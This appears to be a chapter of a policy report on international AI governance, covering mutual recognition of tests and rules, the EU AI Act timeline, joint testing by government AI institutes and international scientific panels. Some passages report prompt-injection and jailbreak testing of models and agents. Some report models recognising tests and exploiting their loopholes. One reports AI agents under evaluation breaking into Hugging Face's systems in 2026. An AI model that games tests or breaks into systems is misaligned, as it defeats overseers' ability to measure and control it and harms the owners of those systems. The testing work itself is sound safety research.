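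When filters and permissions fail, either side must be able to disconnect. Network owners have always been able to do this with BGP routes, and they drop neighbours that send false ones. But disconnection can also be used to apply pressure. If one company ran the gateway for both regions, its home government could order it to cut the other off, much as the US government pressed SWIFT to drop Iranian banks. Separate gateways on each side, with a published specification, would let either region stop dangerous traffic on its own authority without controlling the other's links to third countries. The two sides would also need to agree beforehand on how to cut one service without cutting all of them, whom to tell (computer emergency teams are the obvious choice), and what evidence would allow them to reconnect.

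## Accepting another region's tests and rules as good enough

When the Dutch importer's agent receives a certificate from a Chinese registry, someone in the Netherlands has to decide whether to accept it. Governments face the same decision when a foreign AI system has been approved in its home region. Repeating every test in every region makes small developers pay for the same work several times, and they may give up on some markets. But a region that accepts foreign approvals too easily makes its safety depend on the most careless regulator it trusts.

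### Five arrangements

Suppose a company in region A makes a program that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it in region B. The regions could handle the sale in five ways, listed from most to least uniform.

| Arrangement | How B treats the program | Who gives up what |
|---|---|---|
| **Identical rules** | Applies the same law as A | Both give up changing that law alone |
| **Mutual recognition of rules** | Admits it because it is legal in A | Both give up setting the rules for imports from the other |
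| **Mutual recognition of test results** | Keeps its own rules but lets a laboratory in A test for them | Both give up doing all the testing themselves |
| **One-sided equivalence** | Admits it after judging that A's different rules protect as well as B's | B gives up some control but can take it back; A must keep B satisfied |
| **Mapping table** | Demands full compliance, but shows which of A's requirements match its own | Neither gives up anything |

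Mutual recognition of rules requires the most trust, because a region's citizens will use products that their own parliament might have banned. EU members practise it among themselves, but they have a shared court to enforce it, which rival powers lack. In 1979 the European Court of Justice made West Germany admit a French blackcurrant liqueur that was weaker than German law allowed.

Mutual recognition of test results, unlike recognition of rules, leaves region B's law unchanged. Laboratories in region A have to learn B's rules, and a product that fails them cannot be sold in B even if it is legal in A.

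A region can recognize another's rules as equivalent without a treaty, so it can grant or withdraw that recognition quickly. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse while pressing Switzerland to conclude a wider treaty, although the exchanges had not become any less safe. Relying on another region's equivalence decision therefore gives that region a little leverage.

### Medicine factories and secure software

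The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covered six areas. For telecoms equipment, it worked much as the table describes, with laboratories on each side testing to the other side's requirements. It failed for electrical safety because the American workplace-safety agency insisted on approving European laboratories itself.

The part on medicines required more, because each side was to rely on the other's inspections of drug factories, carried out under the other's own procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to judge whether each European inspectorate was as good as its own. It did not finish, and the medicines part went unused for almost two decades.

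A 2012 American law gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspectors. From 2014, FDA staff watched European officials audit their own national inspectorates. The FDA accepted inspections from the first eight countries in November 2017 and from all 28 by July 2019. By then both sides also had a practical motive, since inspectors who no longer had to visit factories in Belgium or New Jersey could visit factories in India or China. The original agreement had not provided for this kind of observation and had given both sides little reason to hurry.

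Mutual recognition was easier to start under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of IT products, because its members used the same rules. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed in 1998 to accept each other's certificates, and about thirty countries eventually took part. The standard has seven levels of scrutiny, and members recognised certificates up to the fourth.

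But evaluators at the higher levels had to rely more on judgment, and laboratories in different countries judged differently. Manufacturers could also write their own security claims, so two firewalls at the same level might have passed different tests. In 2014 the members, which never included China, stopped recognizing each other's evaluations above the second level, except for products tested against a detailed profile that several countries had written together for that type of product. A smaller group of European countries kept accepting each other's evaluations up to the fourth level, and at higher levels for smart cards.

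Narrowing the Common Criteria arrangement probably saved it, because recognition then applied only where two laboratories could be expected to reach the same result. Tests for most dangerous AI abilities are still far from that consistent. A Common Criteria certificate also covers only one version of a product in one configuration, which was already awkward for software that needed monthly security updates.

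### Data transfers and the Schrems judgments

EU law lets companies send personal data freely to a foreign country once the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. These adequacy decisions are a large-scale example of one-sided equivalence. Around fifteen countries and territories have received one, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The decisions for the United States have covered only companies that promise to follow certain rules.

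The European Commission first accepted American data protection as adequate in 2000, under a scheme called Safe Harbour. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, an Austrian law student, Max Schrems, complained that American intelligence agencies could access the data Facebook held on him. In 2015 the European Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision. It ruled that foreign protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and that Europeans had no effective legal remedy in the United States. The Commission and the US government negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, which more than 5,000 companies joined. The court annulled that too in 2020, in a case that also arose from a complaint by Schrems.

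The current decision dates from 2023 and relies on a review court created by a US presidential order. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. A later president could revoke the order, so companies still cannot be sure the arrangement will last.

The annulments made data transfers more expensive and less certain but did not stop them, because most companies switched to contracts that bind the recipient. Both judgments were based mainly on what the American state could demand, rather than on companies' own conduct. An equivalence decision on AI could fail in the same way if the home government had secret powers to alter a developer's model or read its users' requests.

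### How aviation regulators rely on each other

The 1944 Chicago Convention obliges each member to accept the airworthiness certificate of an aircraft's home state if that state's standards meet a common minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets this minimum. Since 1999 it has audited national regulators, checking their laws, staff and inspections.

ICAO cannot ban airlines from flying, but its member countries can. In 2015 it announced a significant safety concern about Thailand's regulator. Japan, South Korea and China restricted new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States later downgraded Thailand's rating. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

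Most regulators rely heavily on the regulator in the manufacturer's country when they approve a new aircraft design. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approved Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. The aircraft had an automatic system that could push its nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

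China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the EU followed a day later. The FAA waited until 13 March, after most other regulators had acted. European officials then did their own review and let the aircraft fly again about two months after the FAA did. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. European regulators now examine more of the safety-critical parts of American designs themselves, but both sides still accept most of each other's work.

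Relying on the FAA had made the failure harder to see, since foreign regulators had little reason to look closely at what it had approved. But each could ground the aircraft at once without asking Washington, which limited the damage. Rival powers still cooperated afterwards, when the FAA invited nine other regulators, including China's, to examine how it had certified the aircraft.

### Certifying jurisdictions

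*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI. A new International AI Organization would certify states, rather than companies or individual models, by checking their oversight against common standards. Members would ban imports of "goods whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export inputs such as specialised chips to those jurisdictions, and the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification. Besides ICAO, the proposal borrows from the International Maritime Organization, which sets safety standards for ships, and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

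The design requires auditing some two hundred governments, which is a smaller job than auditing every developer. It lets each government write its own law as long as the results meet the standard. It also gives a lax region a reason to improve, which matters when one region's failure can harm all the others.

No government has founded such an organisation, though researchers still cite the idea, for example in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). One likely reason is that the organisation would rely on the threat of shutting out countries that fail its examination. Few countries could do without American AI as easily as they could do without some Thai flights, and the United States would be unlikely to submit to an examiner that might fail it.

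The import ban would also be very hard to apply. A customs officer can check an aircraft's papers but cannot tell whether a designer in an uncertified country used AI to draw a chair. A ban limited to frontier models and the services built on them would be more practical, though it would do little about open-weight models that people had already downloaded. The export half already exists in a cruder form. American chip controls group countries by their relations with Washington, and hardly at all by the quality of their AI oversight.

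### Functional equivalence and its 327 documents

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, think the regions could already accept more of each other's tests and rules than their laws suggest. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, they call this functional equivalence, meaning that different institutions and rules can achieve similar outcomes. They advise the United States to stop exporting its own model and compare functions instead, and the EU to accept audits of particular sectors as an adequate alternative to its own methods.

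The researchers analyzed 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024, with 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) and 71 from the G20 group of large economies. They used a language model to sort the texts by theme, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. All four forums prioritized the same ten themes, including education, work, climate and gender equality.

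Turobov and colleagues use bias in AI systems as one of their main examples. APEC recommends trying out rules in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision. ASEAN wants safeguards in place when a system goes into use, the African Union wants to close the social gaps that AI might widen, and the G20 wants training data from many languages and cultures. Turobov and colleagues conclude that the tools differ but "the safety outcome is the same".

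The documents cannot support that conclusion because they show what officials promised and which words they shared, not outcomes such as how many applicants a biased program wrongly rejected. Even the promises differ in force. *Pragmatic pluralism* describes ASEAN as mandating safeguards, but the ASEAN sentence it quotes only states what deployers "should" do.

The idea is even harder to apply to data governance. The African Union stresses state control over data, while APEC promotes its free movement. Turobov and colleagues concede that nobody could merge the two approaches into one policy, but still call them functionally equivalent because each solves its own members' problem. Rules that solve different problems do not substitute for each other. A company required to keep its data in one country under the first approach would still have to keep it there, even if the second approach suited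 the countries that chose it.

In 2024 the group published an earlier study of texts from the UN, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the World Trade Organization and NATO. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) draws on both studies, which cover 1,041 documents in all, and argues that agreement which grows out of shared problems will survive political quarrels better than a negotiated text. That is plausible, but more documents of the same kind do not test it. A survey of published texts also misses unpublished rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because a researcher cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

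The Bennett School's work is more useful as a list of places to start. If two regions both say they want to stop biased hiring, their regulators could each examine the same faulty hiring program and compare what they found, how long the examination took and whether anyone had to fix the program. European judges asked for something similar in the Schrems cases, where they gave less weight to the existence of American privacy rules than to whether a European could get a remedy.

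### What the EU's AI Act asks of foreigners

The AI Act applies to foreign developers without any agreement, because it covers anyone who puts an AI system on the European market. Companies often adopt European rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two, and other governments then copy the rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect." It is weaker for software, since a developer can switch off a feature in Europe or launch there later.

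The EU has also delayed parts of the Act through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main rules for high-risk systems would otherwise have begun to apply six days later. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

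| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, except those below |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that produces sexual images without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
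| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts |

The jurist Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the Act excessive and thinks the amendment mostly gave Brussels more time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real. Because of the delay, Europe's hiring rules have no record, so a foreign government seeking recognition cannot yet show that its own rules work as well.

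Under Article 39 of the Act, a testing body in another country may do the work of a European one if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the same requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. This is mutual recognition of test results, since the foreign body would still test against European rules.

The provision applies to fewer AI systems than it appears to. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but Article 43 lets its maker assess it internally, without an outside tester. Outside testing matters mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed it. General-purpose models are subject to separate duties, and testing bodies do not certify them. Even if the EU signed agreements, the provision would therefore help a foreign maker of AI-guided surgical equipment much more than a frontier developer.

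### Certificates for companies and maps between rulebooks

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is easier to recognise across borders, partly because certification establishes little about any particular product. An auditor in Seoul or Toronto can check whether a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records. Under the AI Act, certification does not by itself create a presumption that a product complies. Only European standards whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal have that effect, although their drafters must take international standards into account.

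Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) warn in *AI Certification* that certificates can fail in two ways. A company may display the symbol without changing its practice, or follow the programme faithfully without achieving its purpose. They recommend relying on criteria that keep their value, such as ethics training for developers, and revising the technical criteria as AI changes. A management standard fits the first recommendation, but a well-managed company can still release a dangerous model.

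Mapping tables require even less. The American standards agency NIST has published tables that match its voluntary framework for AI risks with ISO/IEC 42001 and with AI Verify, Singapore's testing toolkit. Companies can use them to see which evidence they can reuse. Binding laws are harder to match. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU and Colorado classify risky systems differently, that no official table connects such rules, and that certification schemes lack agreements to recognise each other.

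A draft by Microsoft and the nonprofit Partnership on AI tries to organise these connections using "Anchors and Hooks". Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance* defines an anchor as a document that provides a foundation, and a hook as one that builds from it into another subject or level of detail. One anchor is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries wrote a code of conduct for advanced AI. A regulator drafting transparency rules could hook onto this framework by accepting the answers developers have already given under it.

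*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 meeting at which officials and experts discussed the draft. Some warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many texts count as foundations that none organises anything. They saw the OECD's AI principles as among the closest to a universal anchor. The G20, which includes both the United States and China, drew its own principles from them in 2019. But principles that both governments could welcome are too general to settle whether a model has passed a test.

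The participants also listed what mutual recognition would need: common terms, benchmarks and procedures for assessing products. They thought most differences were in language and infrastructure, and few were in underlying goals. This may be true of countries that attend such meetings, but it is less convincing for political speech, surveillance or military use. A mapping table also doesn't oblige a regulator to accept another region's tests or rules.

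### A frontier model that one region approves and another suspects

Suppose region A has certified a frontier model, but region B's experts suspect that it can help a novice make a biological weapon. Both the certification and the suspicion may be reasonable. For example, suppose 100 out of 2,000 models have this ability, and each region's test catches 70% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. A approves 1,740 models, of which 30 are dangerous. If B retests those, and its errors are independent of A's, it flags 192, of which 21 are dangerous.

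A can fairly reply that B's suspicion is probably a false alarm, but B can answer that an 11% chance of releasing a model that gives weapons advice is far too high. Examining 192 models in depth is also much less work than examining 1,740, so a quick second check is useful even when B mostly trusts A. If both regions used the same test, however, B's check would tend to miss the same models as A's and add little.

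Regions A and B may agree on a model's test results but disagree about what to allow. A might allow a model to have dangerous knowledge as long as safeguards stop it from answering, while B might refuse because someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards. Retesting the model can't settle this disagreement. Under mutual recognition of test results, B could still apply its stricter rule, but mutual recognition of rules would oblige it to admit the model. This is a strong reason to avoid mutual recognition of rules for frontier models.

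Where the regions do disagree about facts, an agreement could borrow from aviation:

1. B may suspend the model in its own territory at once, without A's consent.
2. Within three days it tells A which ability it suspects and what kind of evidence it has.
3. Testers from both regions repeat the disputed test on the same version within 30 days.
4. The suspension lapses after 90 days unless B gives reasons for renewing it.

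The deadlines are illustrative, but some expiry date is important because B's developers profit from every day that a foreign competitor is off the market. B's evidence may come from spies or amount to instructions for making the weapon, so B might share only the questions the model answered and whether the answers worked. If B could share nothing, A would have to decide how much weight to give a warning without evidence.

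This procedure works poorly for open-weight models. B could stop companies from offering such a model as a service, but it could not recall copies already downloaded, so any joint test would have to come before release. Updates are a problem for every kind of model. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, but exempts changes that the developer specified in advance. A recognition agreement would need a similar rule, because otherwise A's certificate might cover a model that had changed substantially since A certified it.

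### Recognition without much trust to begin with

Regulators accept foreign tests when they trust the people who carry them out. Sceptics therefore object that recognition between rival powers needs the trust it is supposed to create. The medicines agreement supports this objection, since even two allies with similar standards were unwilling to use it for almost twenty years. The United States and China would start with much less goodwill towards each other and many more secrets to protect.

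Yet the medicines agreement also shows how regulators can escape this circle. The FDA built its confidence in European inspectors gradually, by watching them being audited, accepting eight countries, and adding the rest as the evidence came in. The Common Criteria members preserved their arrangement by limiting it to tests they could reproduce. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) gives governments a five-year plan in which they build trust and verification in months 24 to 48, which is optimistic by comparison.

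A narrow scope helps because regulators can more easily build up a record of how reliable each other's tests are. Suppose B accepts A's certificates for hiring programs but retests some at random. If A's laboratories wrongly pass 5% of the products they certify, and a retest always reveals the mistake, B needs 59 retests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A market with thousands of hiring programs has more than enough to retest. Building a similar record for frontier models would take far longer, since Stanford HAI counted only 95 notable models in all of 2025, and many of those were not at the frontier. For frontier models, regulators would have to judge each other's methods and staff directly, perhaps beginning with joint testing exercises.

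Singapore has started with less dangerous problems. Tanner and colleagues report that it matches companies with outside testers for particular issues, such as discrimination in hiring, and that strong demand led it to begin accrediting the testers. Another region could recognise a few of those testers for one type of product and drop them later without disrupting its other trade. The AI Act likewise lets the European Commission investigate a testing body inside the EU and have its designation withdrawn. Another body can then take over some of its certificates and has twelve months to reassess them.

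Audits are less promising where they would expose something valuable. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's officials inspect a laboratory that tests models for military abilities. They might accept visits to one that tests software for reading X-rays, because the software has little military value and hospitals in both countries could use it. Even then, the visits would have to continue after the first few years of good results. Regulators around the world had decades of good experience with the FAA before it approved the 737 MAX, which had a design flaw that contributed to two fatal crashes.

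## Shared measurement and joint safety research

In autumn 2024, three government laboratories gave the same AI model the same reading test. The American laboratory scored it at 82.7 out of 100, the Singaporean at 77.5 and the British at 73.3, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. A treaty might ban the release of any model that scores above 80 on a test of skill at cyberattacks. If the laboratories' scores on that test differed as much as these did, releasing the model would break the treaty by the American score but not by the other two, even if no laboratory had cheated.

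Regulators who retest products certified by a foreign laboratory already face this problem, but friendly regulators can ask each other about a discrepancy. A rival is more likely to assume bad faith. If honest laboratories can differ by nine points, a government that exceeds a limit by five points can blame the test method, and the other side cannot prove a violation.

Agreeing on a fact is also a smaller step than agreeing on a policy. Two governments can accept the same test result and still disagree, as regions A and B did, about whether safeguards make a model safe enough to release. Accepting the result commits neither government to a rule, so they can do so before negotiating any rules. Politics affects what they choose to measure, since a government that mainly fears unrest will want different tests from one that mainly fears epidemics. But each can add its own tests to a common list,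 which is much easier than merging two laws.

### The network of government institutes

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco a year later, building on a statement that governments had signed in Seoul in May 2024. Its members are institutes or similar offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

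Several of the organizations have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain's body became the AI Security Institute (still AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. After a meeting in San Diego that December, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name is less ambitious but describes the members' existing work fairly well.

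Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under the guide, evaluators who compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, but they may vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. The guide leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and the interpretation of results. It also refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents. The members have therefore agreed first on the easiest kind of test, and a treaty on dangerous models would need the harder ones. UK AISI promises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the next guides will pay particular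 attention to agents.

China is not a member. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It has mostly represented China in discussions abroad rather than testing models itself. Beijing has preferred to work through the UN, where it has a seat and many allies.

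The United States has not made the network more inviting to China. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that American participation is partly meant to "counter authoritarian influence". CAISI tests Chinese models, but without Chinese partners. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on a DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. The figure may well be accurate, but Chinese officials have little reason to accept it from a rival's commerce department.

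### What the joint tests found

The first joint test, in October and November 2024, used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. The three laboratories gave it a reading test, SQuAD2.0, and a set of school mathematics problems, GSM8K.

| Laboratory | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| **Singapore** | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| **United Kingdom** | 94.8 | 73.3 |
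| **United States** | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics gap came from two small technical choices: how the software picked out the model's final answer and how much text the model could write while reasoning. The laboratories found this by exchanging code and reading each other's transcripts, and Singapore's corrected score nearly matched the American one. The reading gap arose because the American team let the model reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. The American laboratory also tested general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, though the worked examples in the prompts were all in English.

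Exchanging transcripts did more to bring the results into agreement than choosing a common test. Two rivals that refused to exchange them would probably have been left with the first set of mathematics scores, yet this is the step a security agency would be most reluctant to allow.

The second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether safeguards hold in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes asked Mistral Large and Gemma 2 about crime, privacy and intellectual property, and tried to trick the models into ignoring their instructions. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. An AI model graded the answers, and speakers of each language then graded them again.

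The human graders found an average of 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Answers in most languages were slightly worse than those in English. Resistance to tricks was the weakest area, with only about half the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. The AI grader disagreed with the humans on 19% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones, usually because an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

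Some of the disagreement came from law and culture. The Canadian institute handled Cantonese, and its graders judged answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some of the questions no longer described misuse under Canadian law. A shared list of questions can therefore measure slightly different things in different countries, even with a perfect translation.

A separate part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, some translated into Japanese and Korean. This time the members agreed on their prompts beforehand and all used the British institute's program, Inspect, which made the results quicker to review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). American staff helped analyse the hacking results. But Vij and colleagues do not list the United States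 as a participant in the language tests, nor was it among the participants in the third exercise.

That exercise, published in July 2025, moved from testing chat to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models that were given simulated tools, such as email and banking programs, and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The list of languages added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were explicit requests for fraud. Others were harmless requests that contained a hidden malicious instruction or a password the agent should not share.

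The larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in 23%, far below their chat scores. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because agents that could not work the tools also failed some innocent tasks. With 156 tasks, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about eight points, so many of the differences between languages may be due to chance. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, which may have changed their behavior. The two AI graders disagreed with humans even more than in the chat test, in 15% to 41% of cases depending on the grader and the language.

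For the hacking part, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks, varying one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce barely improved its results. The models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may be too low. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, hurt one model's results and hardly affected the other's. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* identifies it as Model F. The institutes kept the models' names secret, so outsiders cannot rerun the test to find out which is right.

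### Who writes the scientific assessments

Testing produces new measurements, but governments also need someone to assess what the existing research shows overall. Two international bodies now do this for AI.

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley Park. Britain chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and provides the secretariat together with his institute, Mila. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. More than thirty countries and international organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say and do not recommend policies.

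Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise a test and exploit its loopholes. This affects everything in the previous section, since two regions could agree on every detail of a method and still both get a misleading score.

The United States and China both took part in the interim report. Of the two, only China is on the 2026 list of nominating governments. American science is still well represented, since many of the writers work at American universities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts.

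The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more political origin. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its forty members the following February for three-year terms. They came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies, António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The vote to appoint them was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed (UN, 2026). Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour (Desmarais, 2026). The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian nominee was too close to state institutions. Two members are American despite the US opposition, since members serve as individuals and do not need their government's support.

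The panel warned in its first report, in July 2026, that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed these warnings in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), including Bengio's remark that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm. In September the panel published a brief on an incident that summer when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses the term "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer count on being able to steer, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. A definition that most governments' nominees can accept lets a Chinese and a European regulator check whether they are worried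 about the same thing. The next annual report should inform the UN's second dialogue on AI governance in May 2027.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, and a government that distrusts him has a reason to dismiss both.

The usual model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Governments nominate its authors, and their delegates approve the summary of each report line by line. This gives the summary unusual authority, because no government can easily claim later that it never accepted the findings. It also gives governments a veto, which delegates used in 2014 to remove charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. A full cycle of reports takes five to seven years, which would be too slow to be useful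 for AI.

Scientific findings may not bind governments, even those that approved them. In October 2018 government delegates approved an IPCC report on limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" it. Tony Oweke, who has negotiated on AI for developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific freedom with political acceptance. The *International AI Safety Report* leans towards scientific freedom. Its writers can publish quickly and bluntly, but no government has approved its text.

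### Research that rivals can share

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons themselves worked. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) use this example in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and ask which kinds of AI safety research rivals could share in the same way.

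Cooperating on safety research is difficult because the research often makes AI more useful. Developers trained models on human ratings partly to make them safer, and the same method made chatbots good enough to sell. Bucknall and colleagues therefore judge each kind of research by four risks. Cooperation might advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance for sabotage. The table applies these criteria to two cases they discuss.

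| Risk | Proving how much compute a training run used | Sharing ways to draw out dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Advances AI everywhere** | Unlikely, because it measures the run without improving it | Possible, because better prompting can improve ordinary products too |
| **Helps the rival more** | Little, if both check only an agreed figure | Likely, because the rival can use the method on its own models |
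| **Exposes secrets** | Some, if inspectors see a data centre's security | Likely, if the tests draw on knowledge of weapons |
| **Allows sabotage** | A hidden flaw could let one side fake its figures | Joint tests may give the rival access to models |

The checking tool in the first case is safe enough to share if the two sides design it carefully. They could develop it in public and pay outsiders to find flaws before either side installed it in a real data centre. The measurement method in the second case is unsafe to share because it can also improve a model's performance. Testers discovered that models solved many problems better when told to think step by step, and developers have since built that instruction into some products. A technique that shows testers how well a model can plan an attack would be just as useful to an attacker.

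Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification and on common protocols, such as a standard form for incident reports, is easier to share than joint infrastructure or evaluations. But how much a project reveals depends more on its details than on its category. A visit to a data centre, which is a form of verification, may reveal much more than a joint test for biased answers, which is an evaluation but reveals almost nothing. The paper also leaves the benefits of cooperation for later work, and its contributors all list Western institutions. A country with fewer chips, some of them smuggled, has more to hide in its data centres than in its prompts, so a Chinese official might reverse part of the ranking.

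### Scientists who already talk to each other

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook the United Kingdom as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. However, when the two governments renewed their science agreement for five years in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies.

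Senior scientists have also met privately in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. Bengio, the British-American computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University have taken part. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. They called for research on verification in Venice that September, and met in Shanghai in July 2025.

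The *Singapore Consensus* came from a larger meeting in April 2025, whose more than 100 participants included researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities. It sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It also identifies areas where competitors would gain by sharing results, much as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents.

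These statements are not binding, and the participants are people who already worry about AI. The same few names also recur. The organisation that convenes the dialogues employs two of Bucknall's co-authors on the paper, and Bengio is another, so the dialogues and the paper are not independent support for verification research. Still, the scientists have given officials a list of topics that people from both countries were willing to discuss, which a government that wants to start talks can use.

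### Influenza samples and the question of who benefits

Joint tests and reports happen occasionally, but monitoring AI would need more regular cooperation. Influenza monitoring is a long-running example. Since 1952, laboratories in a World Health Organization (WHO) network have sent virus samples to a few central laboratories, which now include ones in Atlanta, Beijing, London, Melbourne and Tokyo. Twice a year their experts compare the samples and recommend which strains the next vaccines should cover. American officials joined the meeting in February 2025, a month after President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO.

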